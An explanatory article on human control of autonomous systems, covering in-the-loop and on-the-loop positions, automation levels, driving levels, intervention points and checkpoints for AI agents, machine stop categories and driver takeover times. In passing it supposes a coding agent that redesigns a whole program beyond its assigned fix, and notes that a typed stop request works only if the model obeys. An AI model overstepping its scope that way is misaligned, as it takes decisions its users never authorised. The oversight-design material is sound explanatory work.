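# Human control of autonomous systems: where people can step in, whether they can do so in time, and who decides

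## What do "autonomous" and "human in the loop" mean?

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that carries out a task, or part of one, with little or no human intervention. Examples include robotaxis, some drones, many industrial robots and the guns that defend warships against missiles. AI agents, which are AI models with tools for actions such as running code or sending messages, are also autonomous systems. Nearly all of these systems leave some decisions to people. A passenger picks the robotaxi's destination, a sailor can press an abort button, and a programmer approves a command before an agent runs it. Researchers who study human control of such systems examine which decisions remain with people, whether people can make them well and in time, and who is responsible for the result.

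The word "autonomous" has no settled meaning. Nahavandi (2017), in *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots*, defines autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task with no human intervention, or substantially less of it. That is hard to distinguish from automation, which the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines as a device independently carrying out a function that a person used to perform. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguishes the two by predictability, with automated systems behaving deterministically and autonomous ones less so, but concedes that the operator cannot always see the difference. For questions of control, how much and where people intervene matters more than the label, and both are usually described in terms of the control loop.

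### Where a person can stand in the control loop

A machine that regulates something repeatedly senses, decides, acts and observes the result. In a greenhouse watering system, for example, a probe measures the moisture of the soil, and a controller opens a valve if the reading is below a threshold, say 20 per cent. The probe then takes a new reading and the cycle starts again. "Decide" here means only that a program selects an action. Nahavandi similarly describes robots as having one unit for sensing, one for decisions and one for execution. He also cites "observe, orient, decide, act", a version that the military strategist John Boyd devised for fighter pilots, which includes a step of interpretation between observing and deciding.

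A person can stand in three positions relative to this loop.

- **Human in the loop:** the system waits for a person's decision before it acts. The probe reads 18 per cent, the controller sends the gardener a message, and the valve stays shut until she replies.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The valve opens at 18 per cent, the gardener sees this on a display, and she can press a button to close it.
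- **Human out of the loop:** the system acts with no person able to intervene during the action. The gardener has gone home, the controller has no link to her phone, and the valve opens and closes until morning.

Each case has the same probe, valve and threshold, and the cases differ only in whether there is a pause for a reply, a display or a button.

Nahavandi's own examples come from air defence. In his account, the operator of the Patriot antimissile system is in the loop because the system can select a target by rules that people have set but does not fire until the operator confirms. The supervisor of the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, is on the loop because the gun searches for threats, tracks them and fires by itself once the crew has activated it, but the supervisor has an abort button.

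These labels apply only to a specified loop. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a discussion card for project teams in the UK Ministry of Defence, gives the example of an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and launches the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and computes an intercept. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch but not for the guidance to the target, so being told only that the weapon has "a human in the loop" gives a listener very little information. The card also quotes a more careful promise, which at least specifies the actions it covers. In it, the US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 commits to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start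 or end the use of nuclear weapons.

In software, the phrase has a broader meaning. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use it for people who give feedback, check output, make decisions or label data. They trace this breadth to several older traditions that have merged: aviation, where an operator prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where a person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where people's responses become training data. In the strict sense, only the person whose decision the system waits for is in the loop, which excludes someone who labelled training data but cannot stop what the agent later does.

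### Supervisory control

Even the gardener who has gone home chose the threshold. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors while a machine carries out the moment-to-moment control. One loop runs inside another. The controller runs the inner loop every few minutes, reading the moisture and adjusting the valve. The gardener runs the outer loop over days. She looks at the plants, decides they are too dry, sets the threshold to 25 per cent and checks again at the weekend.

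Supervisory control can go with any of the three positions, because the supervisor sets the goal whether she approves each watering, watches the valve or stays away altogether. The division of work between person and machine can also change during operation, which is called adaptive automation. *Human automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) includes the origins of this approach in its short history of the field.

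### Ten levels, then four functions

Three positions make a coarse scale. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, proposed a finer one with ten levels. In the form in which later writers usually cite it, it runs as follows:

1. The machine offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The machine lists all the options.
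3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its program determines whether the person learns of it.
10. It selects and performs every action without regard to the person.

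Level 5 puts a human in the loop, level 6 puts a human on the loop who has limited time to object, and level 10 leaves the person out. Levels 7 to 9 are harder to place, because a person who learns of an action after it starts can intervene only if it is still under way or can be undone. The scale also mixes two kinds of change. Each step up to level 7 changes who chooses or when the person can object, while the steps from 7 to 9 change only what the person is told.

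Another weakness of the scale is that it mostly describes the choice of an action and leaves out how the information behind that choice was obtained. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore rate four functions separately, each from fully manual to fully automatic: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. They meant the model to guide designers in deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they argued that the choice matters because automation changes the work that remains for people and can add new demands for coordination.

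The ratings below illustrate the separation using a typical robotaxi and a typical coding agent (an AI agent that writes and runs software). They are rough judgements, and they assume that the coding agent shows permission prompts, which are requests for a person to approve or refuse one specific action.

| Function | Robotaxi in ordinary traffic | Coding agent with permission prompts |
|---|---|---|
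| Acquiring information | High: its sensors scan the street without human direction | High: it opens and searches files by itself, starting from the user's request |
| Analysing information | High: software identifies road users and predicts their paths | High: the model interprets the code and the error messages |
| Deciding | High: software selects lane, speed and gaps in traffic | Middle: the agent proposes a command and waits (level 5) |
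| Acting | High: software steers and brakes | High: the agent runs the whole command once the user approves |

Suppose someone scores the coding agent's four functions 9, 9, 5 and 9 out of ten and averages them to get a single figure of 8. The user then switches off the permission prompts, so the agent runs its commands and reports afterwards. The score for deciding rises from 5 to 7, but the average rises only to 8.5. The average hides the change that matters most to the user, which is that she can no longer refuse a command before it runs.

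Quoting only the figure for deciding would mislead in the other direction. With the prompts on, a reader might take a "5" to mean that the person weighs each step, yet everything she knows about the step may come from what the agent has gathered and displayed. Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents generate intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. When the first two functions are highly automated, the person's approval in the third can have little substance.

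The robotaxi's row of "highs" also needs a qualification, because it describes ordinary traffic. In a confusing scene, a person elsewhere may give the vehicle information or advice while the vehicle still does the driving. This is remote assistance, which the industry consortium AVSC (2026) calls an important operational function for driverless vehicles. The ratings for analysis and decision drop during this exchange and rise again when the vehicle moves on.

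Both schemes describe a division of labour but do not reliably predict how people will behave within it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with David Kaber that models of this type may not describe operators in complex systems, and that predictions often differ from real-life observations. A rating of "high" or "level 6" describes what a person must do in a given design, but experiments and accident records are needed to show whether people can do it.

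### The driving levels

Road vehicles have their own scale, set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers know as J3016. It sorts driving features into six levels by the roles of person and system. The driving task consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to events on the road, but not choosing the destination or when to travel. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole task on a sustained basis, with or without limits on where and when, so the term applies only from Level 3 upwards.

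| Level | Name | What the system does while engaged | Who must be ready to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or briefly intervenes in an emergency | The driver, who does all the driving |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | The driver, who does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who watches the road and supervises |
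| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Performs the whole driving task within set limits | A "fallback-ready user", who need not supervise but must respond to a request to take over |
| 4 | High driving automation | Performs the whole task within set limits, and handles its own failures | Nobody |
| 5 | Full driving automation | As Level 4, wherever and whenever a typical driver could manage | Nobody |

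The important change for human control comes between Levels 3 and 4. When a Level 3 system reaches its limits, it issues a request and a person must take over. A Level 4 system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition by itself. This is a stable state, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. Systems up to Level 3 disengage immediately when the user requests it, whereas Level 4 and 5 systems may delay disengaging.

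The April 2021 edition is still current. Its international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, has been under revision since August 2023. The robotaxi company Waymo operates at Level 4, and no system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the levels from the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

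A higher level does not mean a better system, though readers easily assume it does. SAE International notes that shuttles on closed courses at airports have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is technically much harder to build. The manufacturer assigns the level based on its design intent, not on what happens on the road, and no complete test exists to verify it. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still formally the fallback-ready user, because the table shows only who is *supposed* to be ready.

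### Autonomous about what, and relative to whom?

SAE International's J3016 avoids the word "autonomous" for two reasons. The word, as people now use it, obscures whether a vehicle depends on communication with outside parties for important functions, and even the most advanced driving systems do not govern themselves, because they run on algorithms and obey users' commands. The first objection concerns self-sufficiency, the degree to which a system can keep running without outside help, energy or services. A solar-powered buoy that records sea temperature for years without a visit is highly self-sufficient, although it makes no choices. The second concerns self-directedness, the degree to which a system chooses its own goals and actions. A coding agent that is asked to fix one fault and goes on to redesign the whole program is quite self-directed, even though it would stop at once if its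 data centre lost power.

Even self-directedness is seldom a property of a whole machine. Puscas considers a weapon that uses machine learning to find and classify a target, then shows it to an operator who decides whether to engage. She argues that the weapon has functions with varying degrees of autonomy, rather than being autonomous as a whole. She adds that no system to date is entirely independent of human control or supervision. A claim of autonomy is therefore usable only if it is clear which decision the system makes and which person cannot override it at the time. Relative to the pilot who launched it, the air-to-air missile is autonomous in choosing its course but not in choosing which aircraft to pursue. The coding agent with its prompts on is autonomous, relative to its user, in choosing which files to read but not which commands to run.

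The robotaxi shows why a claim that a system is autonomous has to specify relative to whom. Its passenger chose the destination and can ask it to stop, but she has no say in when it changes lanes, so it is autonomous relative to her in that decision. The engineers who wrote the driving software do not steer the vehicle either, but they shaped in advance how it would choose, and they can change that with the next update. Whether a system whose goals come from other people can be autonomous in the philosophers' stricter sense of governing itself is a separate dispute, and its outcome does not affect the passenger's position.

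## At what points can a person step in, and what equipment does that take?

An intervention point is a moment or place in a system's operation at which a person can change, stop or reverse what it does. A robotaxi passenger uses one when she picks a destination or asks the vehicle to stop. Most systems have several intervention points, from before the machine starts until after it has finished. At later points the person knows more about what the system is doing but can prevent less of it.

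Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an AI agent to clear out old customer accounts. The agent plans to find every account that nobody has used for two years, delete it and email the customer. But when it writes the command, it enters two months. The owner has seven chances to step in.

| Intervention point | What she must see | What control she needs | What she can no longer prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
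| Setting the goal | What the agent can reach, and how it might misread her request | Instructions, and limits on operations and spending | Nothing yet |
| Approving the plan | The steps, and what each will affect | A way to edit or reject steps | Whatever the agent did while planning, such as reading private files |
| Approving an action | The exact command, and how many accounts it will delete | A yes or no that comes before the command runs | Earlier actions |
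| Interrupting | Progress as it happens | Pause and resume, or a way to take over | Deletions and emails up to that moment |
| Stopping | That something is wrong, though not necessarily what | One control that works whatever the agent is doing | The same, plus any harm from halting halfway |
| Reversing | A record of each change and of the earlier state | A backup or an undo function | Effects outside the system, such as emails |
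| Repairing | Who suffered what harm | Money, staff and a channel for complaints | The harm itself, which she can only make good |

Goals stated in ordinary language leave a lot open. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) gives the example of "Handle my travel", which doesn't set a spending limit or specify whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. The paper recommends translating such requests into limits that software can enforce, such as named resources, permitted operations, and caps on value and time. Limits set at the start apply even when nobody is watching. A cap of 100 deletions a day would have contained the shop owner's problem, even though she never foresaw a mistake about months and years.

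Approving a plan is most useful when carrying it out takes a lot of resources. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a review tool that lets users edit an agent's plan before such work begins. In the shop, though, the plan is correct and the error is in the command. Zhu and Cai note that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value at a lower level, while an operator who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. The two approvals catch different errors, so neither can replace the other. Both have to come before the action. If an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, Zhu and Cai call that notification rather than control.

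An interruption preserves the state of the work, so the owner can pause the agent after 300 deletions, correct the figure and let it continue. A stop ends the run, and someone then has to work out which accounts the agent deleted.

A person can usually reverse only part of what a system has done. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) follows single actions from permission through to recovery and complaint, and finds that a safeguard often covers one kind of action but not another. A system may have a checkpoint for deleting files but none for sending messages, and a rollback can restore a code repository while a sent message stays public. The shop owner can likewise restore the accounts from a backup but cannot recall the emails. Physical actions are even harder to reverse because, as Zhu and Cai point out, they generally have no equivalent to restoring a software snapshot. Repair also involves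 people who never operated the system. A customer who lost an account must be able to identify the action that caused the loss to complain effectively, but *When Agents Act Unwatched* notes that complainants may have no identifier for that action, even where a policy gives them the right to object.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Stopping has the longest engineering history of the seven. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* gives for the company's robot arms:

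- Category 0: cut the power immediately.
- Category 1: bring the machine to a controlled stop under power, then cut the power.
- Category 2: bring the machine to a controlled stop and keep the power on.

The categories differ in how the machine moves as it stops. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint of the arm brakes as fast as possible in a category 0 stop and the arm can leave its programmed path, while in a category 1 stop it stays on the path. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from an ABB robot manual on ManualsLib, describes a category 1 stop in which the motors brake the robot and the controller removes their power after about one second.

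Cutting power at once is not always the safest choice, because parts already in motion can keep moving. A heavy spinning part without a mechanical brake will coast, and using the motor to brake it may stop it sooner. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the machine's zone of operation while it coasts down. The stops a machine must have depend on a risk assessment and on what the machine does, according to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*. Category 2 is useful for brief pauses because the motors hold their position and work can resume quickly. However, *Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, says that only categories 0 and 1 are acceptable for shutting down in danger.

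The current text of IEC 60204-1 is the sixth edition, from 2016, with an amendment. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two as a consolidated version (IEC, 2021), which it still included in a set of related standards issued in July 2026 (IEC, 2026). The IEC is preparing a seventh edition and approved a draft for the next formal stage in February 2026.

### What an emergency stop must do

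The emergency stop has its own standard, ISO 13850, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO began a periodic review of the current edition (ISO, 2015) in October 2025. The standard requires that a single human action trigger the stop, and that the function always be available and override every other function in every operating mode. The stop must not, however, defeat other protection, such as fire suppression or a mechanism that releases a trapped person. It stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

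The stop must also halt hazardous movement without creating additional hazards or requiring further action from anyone, and the designer must ensure that a person can decide to press the button without thinking about the consequences. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller has no time to consider whether a sudden halt will drop the load. The designer has to account for that beforehand by choosing the stop category, the rate of deceleration and the order in which parts shut down.

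ISO's standard treats the emergency stop as a supplement to guards and other safeguards, never a replacement for them. The stop works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button. The standard also exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

### A wired stop and a stop command

A red stop button on a machine can work very differently from one on a touchscreen, though the two may look the same. In the classic wired design, an electric current holds a switch closed, and the motors draw their power through that switch. Pressing the button breaks the current, so the switch springs open and the motors lose power. This works even if the control program has crashed or is computing nonsense, because the program plays no part in the sequence. A broken wire, which is a common fault, also cuts the current and stops the machine, and that is the safer outcome.

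A stop command has to pass through software. The screen must register the touch, a network may have to carry the message, and the control program must read it, give it priority and signal the motors to brake. A failure at any of these steps can leave the machine running while the person believes she has stopped it. The fault that led her to send the command may also prevent the program from carrying it out.

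A Category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts its power. Under Schneider Electric's definitions, either the ordinary control system or dedicated safety devices can start the braking, and the braking itself is not safety-relevant. The protection therefore has to come from the power cut. If the timer for that cut is independent of the control program, the power is still cut when the timer runs out, even if the program fails to brake. On the ABB robot, the timer is set to about a second.

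The stop is independent if it does not rely on the software it may have to override. ISO 13850 refers designers to standards for programmable safety systems, so a separate safety computer may be enough, without a plain wire.

The same distinction applies to AI agents. If a user types "please stop", the agent stops only if the model follows the instruction. If she presses a stop button, the surrounding program can stop calling the model, whatever the model was about to produce. An administrator can also withdraw the agent's passwords or shut down its computer from outside, which can work even if the surrounding program is faulty. None of these methods cancels an order that another company's server has already accepted.

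In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic previewed its Model Hardware Standard, a common software layer that lets agents find and operate laboratory and manufacturing devices. Zhu and Cai argue that such an interface needs emergency stops independent of the model and interlocks on the devices themselves, because its commands make machines move.

### Machines with no safe unpowered state

A wired stop can cause an accident if the machine needs power to stay upright. A two-legged robot balances by continuously adjusting its joints, so it falls when the stop cuts its power. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some models now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms) and quotes a safety engineer's warning that one could "fall over and crush you".

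The standard stop categories suit such a robot poorly. A category 0 stop can create the additional hazard that ISO 13850 forbids. A category 2 stop keeps the robot standing, but its motors stay powered next to the person who pressed the button, and wenglor's guide rules out category 2 for dangerous situations. That leaves a form of category 1 in which the robot lowers itself to the ground under power and then switches off. This works only if the joints and balancing software still function, and they may not in the emergency that prompted the stop.

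Neura Robotics, a German manufacturer, has tried to plan for that case in a 176-pound (80-kilogram) two-legged robot. The company's founder told Mint that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to regain its balance and, if it cannot, collapses onto itself. This is the maker's account of the design, and a controlled collapse would still need testing with people nearby.

Existing standards leave a gap for self-balancing robots. In a report on humanoids, the engineers' association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or that stand without active balancing. According to the case for a new standard published by the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover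 factories.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap for industrial settings. It is at the committee draft stage and covers self-balancing robots, whether they move on legs, wheels or anything else. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, explained this scope in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). The industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is, so the experts based the scope on whether a machine may fall when its power fails, which matters for safety. The project therefore treats such a fall as a hazard that designers must address. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and they aim to publish around May 2028. Until then, makers of walking robots have no dedicated ISO standard to follow when they design an emergency stop.

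The problem is clearer with aircraft, because cutting the power does not bring them to a safe stop. A small drone with four rotors drops if its motors stop, and an aeroplane can glide without an engine but still has to land somewhere. To be useful, a "stop" command has to make the aircraft do something else, such as hover, return or land at once.

Road vehicles lie in between. A car can stand still without power, but not safely in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing. A Level 4 vehicle that cannot continue is therefore designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", which means the lowest risk available in the circumstances and may still be considerable. A robotaxi that loses one camera may be able to reach the hard shoulder, but one that loses its steering may only be able to brake in its lane with the hazard lights on.

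Reaching such a state takes working brakes, steering, sensors and computing for the whole manoeuvre, so designers duplicate the parts it depends on. The best stop button on a factory machine bypasses the software, but a passenger's stop button has to send a request that the driving software carries out, because cutting the power in a moving car could leave it in a dangerous place.

### Stepping in without stopping

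A person can make smaller corrections to a machine without shutting it down. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, illustrates the need for this with emergency braking in lorries. When cars join a motorway close in front of a lorry, the braking assistant may brake unnecessarily. Some drivers switch it off where this happens and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it resumes and signals that it is on again.

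Interventions in his sense are always temporary. He excludes emergency stops, because they end the process, and permanent changes of settings, which he calls reconfiguration. He defines an intervention interface as one that systematically supports every reasonable kind of intervention in an automated system, including ending the intervention and revising unwanted effects.

He sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they take. A driver using automatic parking might pause the car while a group of small children passes (level 1), or take over the steering to keep the wheels off the soil around a tree (level 2). She might also tell the car to change direction farther from obstacles just this once (level 3). At the higher levels, a person experiments to see how the system responds, makes changes that take effect later, or makes changes that affect several connected processes at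 once. The levels differ in how much planning they take, because a person has to anticipate more when feedback is less immediate.

Herrmann lists seven main things an intervention interface must provide. The table applies them to a coding agent and to a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals, as seen from the passenger's seat. The entries describe plausible designs, and actual products vary.

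| Requirement | Vehicle without steering wheel or pedals | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Information for deciding whether and how to step in | A display of the route, the road users it has detected and the reason for any wait | The plan, the next command and the changes so far |
| A clear beginning and end, and clarity about who is in control | "Pulling over" until the vehicle stands still, then "waiting for you" | A visible paused state, with nothing still running in the background |
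| Controls that are quick to reach and easy to use | A button within reach of every seat with the belt fastened | One key that halts the run without a confirmation dialogue |
| A quick way to end the intervention and undo its effects | "Continue trip"; a missed exit means a new route | Resume from the same point; restore files, though not sent messages |
| A record for later review | Time, place and, if the passenger gives one, reason | Commands, approvals, refusals and comments |
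| A choice among kinds of intervention | Pause, new destination, perhaps a gentler driving style; no taking over | Pause, edit the plan, write the code by hand, change a rule |
| Separate access to sensing, deciding and acting | Little: she can report an obstacle to staff but cannot correct the vehicle's picture of the street | Correct a misread file, change the decision or block the command |

The vehicle falls short in the last two rows. Without a steering wheel, the passenger cannot take over the driving. A vehicle could still accept short commands such as "slow down", which Herrmann's level 2 also includes, but otherwise she can only make requests to the software or to staff elsewhere. Whether that makes her less safe depends on whether she could have used a wheel well at short notice. The coding agent can meet nearly the whole list because copying and restoring files is easy, but it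 again falls short on anything that has left the system.

Herrmann proposes the requirements on this list based on established design rules and on research into how people and technology work together in organisations. He says no empirical studies have yet derived such requirements. He knows of no complete intervention interface in use, only single features such as the party mode of a heating system. He also observes that people avoid pressing emergency stops when the restart is slow and costly, and prefer to let a faulty process run. ISO 13850 requires that people be able to press the button safely without stopping to think, but it cannot remove the delay and expense of restarting. People may be readier to use a pause function.

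### Where an AI agent should ask

Designers have to choose where to put checkpoints, the places where an agent waits for a person, rather than have it ask for approval before every action. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that people's attention is limited and that they review requests less well when the requests are frequent or hurried.

*Agent-Native Applications* describes three ways to trigger a checkpoint. Developers can specify in advance which actions need review, the agent can request review when it is uncertain, or an orchestrator, the program that coordinates several agents, can call for review when it detects odd behaviour or rising costs. Rules set in advance cover only the situations that someone foresaw. An agent's request depends on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, so, like a stop command, it relies on software that may be at fault.

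An agent can also ask because of the kind of action it is about to take. *Agent-Native Applications* names high-stakes and irreversible actions, and it also makes sense for the agent to wait before acting outside its assigned scope, because nobody has authorised that. In the shop, a rule to ask when unsure would not have helped, because the agent had no doubt about its two months. A rule to ask before irreversible actions would have made it check before sending the emails, and also before the deletions if there was no backup.

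Several writers give reversibility the most weight. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026), which describes a system of agents for developing economic theory, places human checkpoints where a late reversal would be most disruptive, since a flawed assumption at the start can spoil every later stage. Where an action is easy to undo, reviewing it afterwards may be enough. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI models that write, defend and test software, calls reversibility the single most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". It also considers how severe the harm would be, whether anything independent of the model can check the result, and whether an attacker could shape the information the agent acts on.

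The paper's remaining criterion is the time available for a decision divided by the time a competent person needs to review it. If this ratio is below one, a person cannot approve each action in time, and the designer must either let the system act without approval or not automate the action.

This criterion can conflict with reversibility. Suppose a security agent discovers at night that a secret key to the company's payment system has appeared on a public website. Deleting the key would lock out thieves, but it would also halt all payments until staff create a new key and install it everywhere. Because the deletion is irreversible and expensive, there is good reason to wake somebody first. But if thieves are likely to find the key within five minutes and the engineer on call needs twenty to wake up, log in and understand the problem, the ratio is 0.25, and her approval will come too late.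 The other grounds do not settle whether the agent should act alone. It is confident and the task is within its scope, but an attacker could have planted a false report to make the company shut down its own payments.

Changing the action can reduce this conflict, though no ranking of the criteria removes it. If the payment system allows the agent to suspend a key without deleting it, the agent can suspend the key immediately and leave the deletion to the engineer. A false alarm then costs the company about twenty minutes of sales, and she can restore the key with one command. The company must already have built the suspend function and authorised the agent to use it while she is asleep.

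## Can a person who is only watching take over in time?

A person on the loop can prevent harm only if her intervention takes effect before the harm occurs. She has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and do it, and then the machine has to respond. Together these steps must take less time than the hazard allows:

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + machine's response < time until the harm

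When a person works from a distance, the signal delay in each direction adds to the time they need to take over. The condition applies equally to factory robots, missile batteries and cars, but researchers have measured it most often in cars.

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when a stationary lorry appears 150 metres ahead. Without braking, the car would reach the lorry in 5 seconds. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so firm braking at 7 m/s² takes 30² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 64 metres. The car covers the other 86 metres in about 2.9 seconds, so the driver has only that long to do everything needed before the brakes take effect.

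Small delays matter a lot because the car does not slow down while the driver works out what to do. If she starts braking after 2.7 seconds, the car stops 5 metres short of the lorry. If she starts after 3.1 seconds, it hits the lorry at about 36 km/h, and after 4 seconds, at about 79 km/h. Steering around the lorry may need less room, but the driver must first check that the next lane is free.

### How long drivers take

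Takeover time is the time from a request or warning until a person begins to control the system. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants and is the largest collection of measurements. In a typical study, the participant sits in a driving simulator with hands and feet off the controls while the car drives itself. A signal sounds or a hazard appears, and the researchers measure how long the participant takes to brake, steer or press a button.

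The average over 520 group means was 2.72 seconds. In the motorway example, an average driver would therefore stop with about a seventh of a second to spare. The group means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because the tasks differed. In one study, participants only had to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign, and they averaged 0.87 seconds. In another, they had a 60-second countdown and took about 20 seconds.

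Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies, which gives a better idea of what causes the differences.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time available instead of short | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
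| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request (few studies) | −1.41 s |

The first row shows that takeover time is not a fixed human limit. Drivers who have more time use it to check their mirrors and settle into position, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. A driver who takes over quickly may have had to brake or swerve violently. Zhang and colleagues point out that their analysis covers the speed of takeovers, not their quality.

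Most experiments of this kind put drivers under pressure, but *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested handovers that were not urgent. Its 26 participants sat in a simulated car at 70 mph (113 km/h), either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper, until the car asked them to take control. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The newspaper readers were slower and varied more. The upper figure is relevant to routine handovers, such as at the end of a motorway, but it does not show that a driver would take 25 seconds to respond to a lorry in her path. The researchers warn that using a lead time from emergency studies, for example seven seconds, could make drivers brake harshly or swerve during a handover that did not need to be urgent.

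Later work has produced similar averages. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022), 30 people in a simulator took an average of 3.12 seconds (standard deviation 0.62). Even that average would be too slow for the motorway example. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found no agreement on a takeover time for all situations. They cite a set of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers that averaged only 1.14 seconds, and warn that times from real cars can differ substantially from simulator times.

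### Why the slowest drivers matter more than the average

Two groups of ten drivers facing the lorry could have the same average response time but different outcomes. If everyone in the first group takes 2.7 seconds, they all stop. If nine drivers in the second group take 2.2 seconds and the tenth, who was looking at her phone, takes 7.2, the average is still 2.7 seconds, but the tenth driver crashes at full speed.

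Real takeover times resemble the second group more than the first. Liang and colleagues report that the distributions are typically skewed, with a considerable share of drivers needing much longer than the average. Zhang and colleagues found that groups with a higher mean also tended to have a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), so the mean gives some information about slow drivers. But they say their results cannot establish how much time is safe, since accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep. If only one takeover in 100,000 goes wrong in this way, it will almost certainly not occur in an experiment with 30 participants, but it will happen regularly across a large fleet.

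The reported means also tend to leave out the slowest cases, because they exclude participants who do not react at all before the collision. Practice lowers the means further, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, and people are about a second faster the second time. An owner whose car has driven itself without trouble for months has not had this practice.

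Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise suggest that less than seven seconds is too little for a fully distracted driver to take over, and that ten seems adequate. At 30 m/s, though, a car travels 300 metres in ten seconds, so its sensors have to recognise the hazard from that far away. Drivers may also mistake very early requests for false alarms. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long its particular driver will need and add a buffer. That would suit a range of drivers better than one fixed figure, provided the prediction is right for the slow ones. Liang and colleagues say the approach needs more research.

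Some cars on the road give drivers far less time than any of these proposals. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of two real vehicles in situations beyond their limits. The cars alerted the driver to take over an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left the lane. Both times are shorter than the fastest group mean in Zhang and colleagues' collection. A driver could keep either car in its lane only by watching the road and acting before the alert.

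### Out of the loop

Takeover experiments mostly test people who expect to take over soon. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, requests came 30 to 45 seconds apart. People who supervise reliable automation may wait hours or weeks for a problem, and the wait affects how well they respond.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why taking over is hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process control in plants such as refineries and power stations. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means monitoring the plant and taking over when the automation fails. But manual skill fades without practice, and an operator who has not been controlling the plant lacks a current picture of its state. She also needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong when she takes over. Monitoring is hard too. Bainbridge cited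 vigilance research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where little happens.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. When the system failed, those who had relied on more automation took longer to decide by themselves. The delay was associated with poorer situation awareness, meaning they perceived and understood less of what was going on. Participants lost less awareness when they had kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to participants receiving information passively instead of actively working through it.

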